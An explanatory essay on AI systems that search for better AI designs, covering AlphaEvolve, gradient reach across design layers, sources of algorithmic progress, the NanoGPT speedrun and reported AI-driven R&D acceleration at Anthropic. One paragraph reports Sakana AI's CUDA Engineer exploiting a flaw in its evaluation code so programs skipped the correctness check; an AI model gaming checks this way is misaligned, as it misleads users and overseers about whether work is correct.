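Even with a good proposer, a search has to score its candidates. AlphaEvolve can use about 100 hours of computing per candidate, so a search with 5,000 candidates would take half a million hours. A large training run takes far more than 100 hours of computing, so nobody can test thousands of changes that way. AlphaEvolve can't handle tasks that need laboratory work by hand.

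Writing the score is also hard. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who worked with AlphaEvolve for many months to find out which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems, where a good formulation or a hint about a relevant theorem could determine whether the search succeeded or got stuck.

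### When a high score means little

Search exploits any gap between the score and what the user wants. In February 2025, Sakana AI announced large speedups for GPU programs written by its AI CUDA Engineer. Outside users found that some of the programs were not faster. Sakana AI then acknowledged that its system had found a flaw in the evaluation code that let some programs avoid the check for correct answers. A search can find such a flaw by chance. If one edit in a thousand disables the check, the edited program gets an excellent score and becomes a parent for later programs.

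The most reliable protection is to limit what the search can change. In Google's data centers, AlphaEvolve's rule only ranks machines that the existing system has found suitable, so a bad rule can waste capacity but can't send a job to a machine that can't run it. For matrix multiplication in Gemini's training, AlphaEvolve could change how the work was divided but not the mathematics. Autoresearch lets the agent rewrite the training file but not the file that prepares the data. Where the search could change everything, as with the attention code, Google tested each version on random inputs, and human experts checked that the final version was correct for all possible inputs.

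AlphaEvolve can optionally use a language model to score programs on qualities that are hard to measure, such as simplicity. This creates a risk that the search will find programs that the model scores highly but that lack those qualities.

Even a correctly measured score can mislead if the trials are too small. A five-minute training run favors changes that help early, as short windows do in learning-rate tuning. It may also favor a small network, which completes more updates in the time allowed, even though a larger one would do better after a week. An agent that checks the same validation text 700 times can also gradually overfit to it.

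The remedy is to test the winners on something the search has not used. Google scored its data center rule on recent workloads that AlphaEvolve had not used, then confirmed the gain after deployment. Chen and colleagues retested the optimizers from their search on progressively larger tasks before choosing Lion. Karpathy's 11% also comes from this kind of test, and is better evidence than the 20 separate improvements on the small model. But his larger model was still small, and a change that helps there may not help a model a thousand times its size.

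## Estimating how much of AI design gradients cannot reach

Language models that rewrite training code revive an old argument about whether AI can keep improving faster than people can understand it. In 2011 Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves disputed the inventor Ray Kurzweil's prediction that technology would advance at an ever faster rate. They argued that a "complexity brake" would slow progress, because researchers find more complexity as they learn more about a complicated system. Their main example was the brain. Understanding its structure "is getting harder as we learn more", they wrote in a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011).

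AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* breaks the argument into steps. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. To get the software, people would have to understand the brain in detail, duplicate a brain, or build something equivalent from scratch. Understanding the brain well enough by 2045 would require scientific progress to accelerate massively.

In an early reply, *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, Cannon (2011) pointed out that people can reproduce a system without understanding it, by scanning and simulating it. Neural networks later became a better example, because gradient descent sets billions of weights without anyone knowing what most of them do. A skeptic can answer that people still choose the architecture, data and optimizer and write the code, and that most of these decisions have no useful gradient, so the brake would still apply to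 them.

Not everything outside gradient descent requires understanding. Random edits, which involve no understanding, produced the Lion optimizer. But search without a gradient usually needs many more trials, so it matters how much of the design depends on such search.

### Ten layers of a system

| Layer | Type of variable | Usable gradient? | What developers use now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, trained to predict text | Continuous, up to billions or more | Yes | Backpropagation with Adam or Muon |
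| Weights, trained on a pass/fail reward | Continuous | Not through the reward, but sampling gives an estimate | GRPO and similar methods, ES in experiments |
| Data mixture | Continuous shares, or a count for each example | Sometimes, if training is smooth enough | Selection rules and trial runs, metagradients in research |
| Hyperparameters | Continuous and whole numbers | Sometimes, for the continuous ones | Trial runs, scaling laws, classical tuning methods |
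| Layer structure | Discrete | Only after relaxation, for options on a list | Human designs, trial runs, some relaxed searches |
| Number formats | Discrete | Not for the choice of format; a substitute slope trains the rounded weights | Manual choice and testing |
| Optimizer | A formula with a few constants | Yes for a learned optimizer, but often a very noisy one | Hand-designed rules, occasionally program search |
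| Kernels (low-level GPU programs) and training code | Program text | No | Engineers, AI agents, systems like AlphaEvolve |
| Prompts and tools | Text and code | Rarely | Manual writing, search by language models |
| Chips | Mostly discrete circuits and layouts | Rarely | Engineers and design software, with some program search |

If we count adjustable numbers, gradients reach almost all of an AI design. Suppose a small language model has 124 million weights, which gradients can tune, and its training code has 1,000 other settings. The weights make up more than 99.999% of the total.

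Counting decisions gives a different answer, which depends on how the decisions are divided into rows. Only the first row has an exact gradient in everyday use, which suggests that gradients reach a tenth of the design under the current division. That fraction would change if one split kernels into hundreds of rows, one for each operation, or merged structure, optimizer and code into a single program.

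Gradients also reach more problems as methods improve. Gradients through hard contact mostly failed in 2021, but ∇Mimic now uses them to train a humanoid's controller. Metagradient descent computes a slope for each of 270,000 training examples, which few people would have tried to adjust one by one.

Neither count reflects importance. A single architecture choice can matter more than millions of weights, so a better measure is how much each change has improved results.

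### Where the measured gains came from

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much individual innovations contributed to progress in language model training. It measures each contribution as a compute-equivalent gain. A new method that reaches the same loss with a tenth of the computation has a gain of 10.

Researchers first replaced the modern components of a small transformer with older ones. Most of the modern components gave a gain of less than a factor of 2. The gains also overlapped. The product of the separate gains, including the one from replacing an LSTM with a transformer, was 21.7-fold, but the measured total was 7.9-fold.

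They then trained models of different sizes, up to 29 million parameters, to see whether the gains depend on scale. A modern transformer and one with 2017-style components improved at nearly the same rate as computation increased. The LSTM improved more slowly. To reach a fairly high loss, it needed about 8 times as much computation as the transformer, and to reach a lower loss, 29 times as much.

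Extending these curves to the computation of a large 2023 training run gave a total gain of about 3,360-fold over the LSTM. Because gains multiply, the shares below use logarithms, so two changes that each give a tenfold gain each get half the credit for the combined hundredfold gain.

| Change | Gain at 2023 scale | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7 | 16% |
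| Other changes in the estimate | 2.6 | 12% |

People, not gradient descent, found the two largest changes. They designed the transformer, and they used scaling laws to find a better balance between model size and training data. An influential 2020 study had recommended putting most extra computation into larger models, but a 2022 study showed that model size and data should grow in equal proportion.

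By this measure, almost all the progress came from design choices made without gradients. But the measure leaves out the contribution of gradient descent, which cancels in the comparison because the LSTM and the transformer both learn their weights that way.

The measure also makes it hard to separate design from computing power. Suppose an architecture gives a gain of 10 on a small budget, and the gain doubles each time the budget grows tenfold. The same architecture then gives a gain of 640 on a budget a million times larger. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that much of the steady progress attributed to better algorithms may have come from growing budgets in this way.

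The choice of baseline matters for the same reason. One of the paper's examples is a series of ever larger transformers that all use a mixture of experts. Their gain grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at a factor of 2 when measured against ordinary transformers.

The estimate of 3,360 depends on a very long extrapolation. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the LSTM's and the transformer's scaling rates by 25% in either direction, and the two largest changes still accounted for most of the gain. The exact multipliers are less certain. An earlier estimate put the total at 22,000, which leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained.

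Better data could account for part of that factor, because Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data selection. They cite a September 2026 article by Patel and Han, "Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data". If that is right, a larger share of progress comes from a layer that metagradients can sometimes reach. The Gundlach study also stops at 2023, so it leaves out most of the recent progress from reinforcement learning.

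### Twenty speedrun records

The NanoGPT speedrun documents small changes in more detail. It is an open competition to train a 124-million-parameter language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight GPUs. *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) lists every record with a short description. Apart from a few technical restrictions, contributors may change anything except the stream of training and test text. Between May 2024 and January 2025, they cut the training time from 45 minutes to 2.93 minutes.

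We can sort the 20 records after the original 45-minute run by their descriptions. A change is numerical if it alters only the value or schedule of a number already in the program, such as the learning rate, the batch size or the width of the attention window. Every other change is a code change, including new layers, number formats and software versions. A record that describes both kinds goes in a separate group.

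| What changed | Records | Combined speedup | Share of total speedup, by logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 11 | 4.0 times | 51% |
| Code and numbers | 6 | 3.3 times | 44% |
| Numbers only | 3 | 1.16 times | 5% |

The three purely numerical records came from widening the attention window gradually during training, halving a cap on the model's outputs and reducing the batch size. The mixed group includes the first record, which came from tuning the learning rate and changing how the model represents word positions. The descriptions don't show how much each part contributed, so numerical tuning accounts for somewhere between 5% and 49% of the total speedup.

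A few classifications are debatable. One record is described only as "Muon improvements", which could mean new code or better constants. Counting it as numerical would lower the code-only share to 47%. The record that introduced a faster attention program is in the mixed group because it also lengthened the text the model processes at once. Moving it to the code-only group would raise that share to 64%.

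None of the descriptions mentions a metagradient. The objective is wall-clock time, which depends on how the GPUs schedule their work, and backpropagation can't differentiate through that scheduling. A metagradient could still help tune settings such as the learning rate if contributors minimized the loss after a fixed number of steps.

The speedrun also shows that the estimate depends on whether we measure computation or labor. The January 2025 record took less than three minutes of training, and nearly all of its arithmetic went into computing predictions and gradients. Contributors took eight months to find the code for that run, and their time went into choices outside gradient descent.

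The contributors did not rely on blind trial and error, however. The optimizer Muon, introduced in the second of these 20 records, came from a mixture of theory and experiment. Muon evens out its updates across directions, but the standard way to do this exactly would have been too slow. A draft paper by Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse led Jordan and colleagues to a faster approximation, which repeats this calculation five times for the strength s of each direction:

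s ← 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵

A direction that starts with strength 0.1 goes to 0.34, 0.99, 0.71, 1.11 and 0.71 in successive steps. The team chose coefficients large enough to strengthen weak directions quickly. The strength never settles at 1, although the theory behind the method suggests it should. Experiments showed that anything between about 0.7 and 1.1 works, so the team could ignore that part of the theory.

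Some of the speedrun's gains carry over to larger models. Jordan reports that the October 2024 version, scaled up to 1.5 billion parameters, matched an older model on a test of common sense and cost $233 to train instead of $576, about 2.5 times less. By then, the small model trained 3.4 to 3.8 times as fast as the original. The two comparisons use different tests, so they don't measure exactly how much of the gain was lost. Jordan also expects some of the tricks to stop working at larger scale.

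### Who does the searching

The list credits people for all 20 of those records. By March 2026, the official history contained 77 records, four of them credited jointly to a person and an AI system. One of those systems found that the compiled program had been ignoring a setting for months. In June, Wang (2026) reported that an AI project by a group called Recursive had cut the record from 79.7 seconds to 77.34.

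The AI company Prime Intellect let agents work on the speedrun by themselves and published about 10,000 logs of their runs. The agents were very good at comparing optimizers, tuning settings and combining known methods, but they struggled to come up with new ideas and needed new records from people to keep improving. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, sometimes spent hours adjusting the same few settings.

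Less is public about the work inside leading companies. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined internal data at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, for 11 weeks and interviewed about 15 employees. It found that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

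METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other ways of analyzing the benchmarks gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, so readers can't check it.

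Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) gives a different figure, the share of AI research and development that AI performs. Claude led 26% of this work in August, up from about 1% early in the year, according to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report. AI collaborated with people on more than 90% of the research but did not work fully autonomously in any part of it. About 30,000 agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time.

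None of these figures show which search method was used. An agent that leads a project might try a grid of learning rates, differentiate through a relaxed set of layer types, write 1,000 kernels and keep the fastest, or work out from theory which single change to try. All four count as work led by AI, but only differentiating through the layer types uses a gradient to make the design choice, and only working from theory depends on understanding.

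The figures also don't divide the work among the layers in the table. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* separates engineering, such as writing code and overseeing training, from research. The 26% covers research and development as a whole, so it could reflect a lot of routine engineering or a smaller amount of work on new architectures. METR's estimate comes from benchmark scores, which show that the models improved but not which changes improved them.

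### The case for a brake

Even if search needs no understanding, skeptics can still expect progress to slow because search needs experiments. Karpathy's autoresearch agent ran 35 experiments for each improvement it found, which took about three hours at five minutes each. If each experiment took a month, running 35 in a row would take almost three years, and running them all at once would need 35 times as many computers. Understanding reduces the number of experiments. If someone can predict which 3 of the 35 are worth running, the search takes three months.

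Small experiments are a poor substitute for large ones if the most valuable ideas help only at large scale. Suppose design A gives a gain of 1.5 on any budget, while design B's gain starts at 0.8, which is worse than no change, and rises by 20% each time the budget grows tenfold. On a budget a million times larger, B's gain is about 2.4. A search that runs only small trials would keep A and discard B.

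Gundlach and colleagues warn that this could happen with real designs. The 2020 study's advice on balancing model size and data shows how small trials can mislead. Later researchers traced its error partly to the small size of the models it used. Developers who followed the advice before a new study corrected it would have wasted computation.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) shows how this could limit even a perfect search for algorithms. Economists usually write capability as the quality of the algorithms, A, times training compute, T. In an extreme alternative, capability is

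min(A, T) × T

If A is 100 and T is 10, capability is 100, and making the algorithms ten times better does not increase it. Doubling T to 20 raises capability to 400. Under this formula, AI researchers could produce excellent algorithms and still have to wait for more chips.

The skeptic concludes that gradients handle the part of AI design that has a fast, accurate signal, and that the rest gets slower and more expensive to test as models grow. If so, the complexity brake arises more because large models are hard to experiment on than because they are hard to understand. Prime Intellect's results fit this view, since its agents worked through known options quickly but depended on people for new ones.

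### The case against a brake

Optimists can point out that the choices gradients can't reach are few and reusable. Once one team has invented the transformer, everyone can use it to train billions of weights. According to Gundlach and colleagues' figures, the benefit of that one choice kept growing as budgets increased, without another idea of the same size. Slow progress on discrete choices may therefore be enough.

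Gradient descent also reaches these choices indirectly, because it trains the language models that propose code and experiments. A stronger model might supply the understanding that the skeptic says is necessary. Allen and Greaves were writing about how fast human science could advance, and an AI researcher would not necessarily have the same limits.

Scale-dependence is less discouraging if researchers cause it themselves. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that algorithms may work best with large amounts of compute because researchers have been looking for ones that do. If compute stopped growing, researchers might look for algorithms that make better use of a fixed amount.

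In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) uses METR's estimate to argue that AI is already speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Capability depends on training compute as well as algorithms. If algorithms normally provide half of the growth in capability and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithmic progress has to become three times as fast for total progress to double. If algorithms normally provide two-thirds, it has to become 2.5 times as fast.

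Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labor and experiment compute matter equally, tripling the rate of progress with more labor alone takes 3² = 9 times as much labor. Cotra assumes algorithmic progress speeds up 2 to 3 times, which is equivalent to 4 to 9 times as much labor. Since easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster, Cotra raises the current labor figure to perhaps 10, and compares this to giving each researcher ten days of work for every calendar day. In informal reports, Anthropic's staff put the labor figure at about 12.

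If that help keeps increasing, the simplest extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. However, Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, questions how much of the speedup comes from AI. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to buy them more compute for experiments. Tadepalli uses a formula in which progress is proportional to

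labor^0.55 × compute^0.45

With compute unchanged, tripling progress takes about 7.4 times as much labor. If labor and compute grow by the same factor, each only has to triple. Tadepalli estimates that accounting for the extra compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration from METR's figure of 80% to less than half.

Cotra and Tadepalli disagree about how far better researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments. If they can do so easily, the layers without gradients will not hold AI back for long. If they can't, progress on those layers will depend on how fast companies add computing power, even if AI proposes every experiment.
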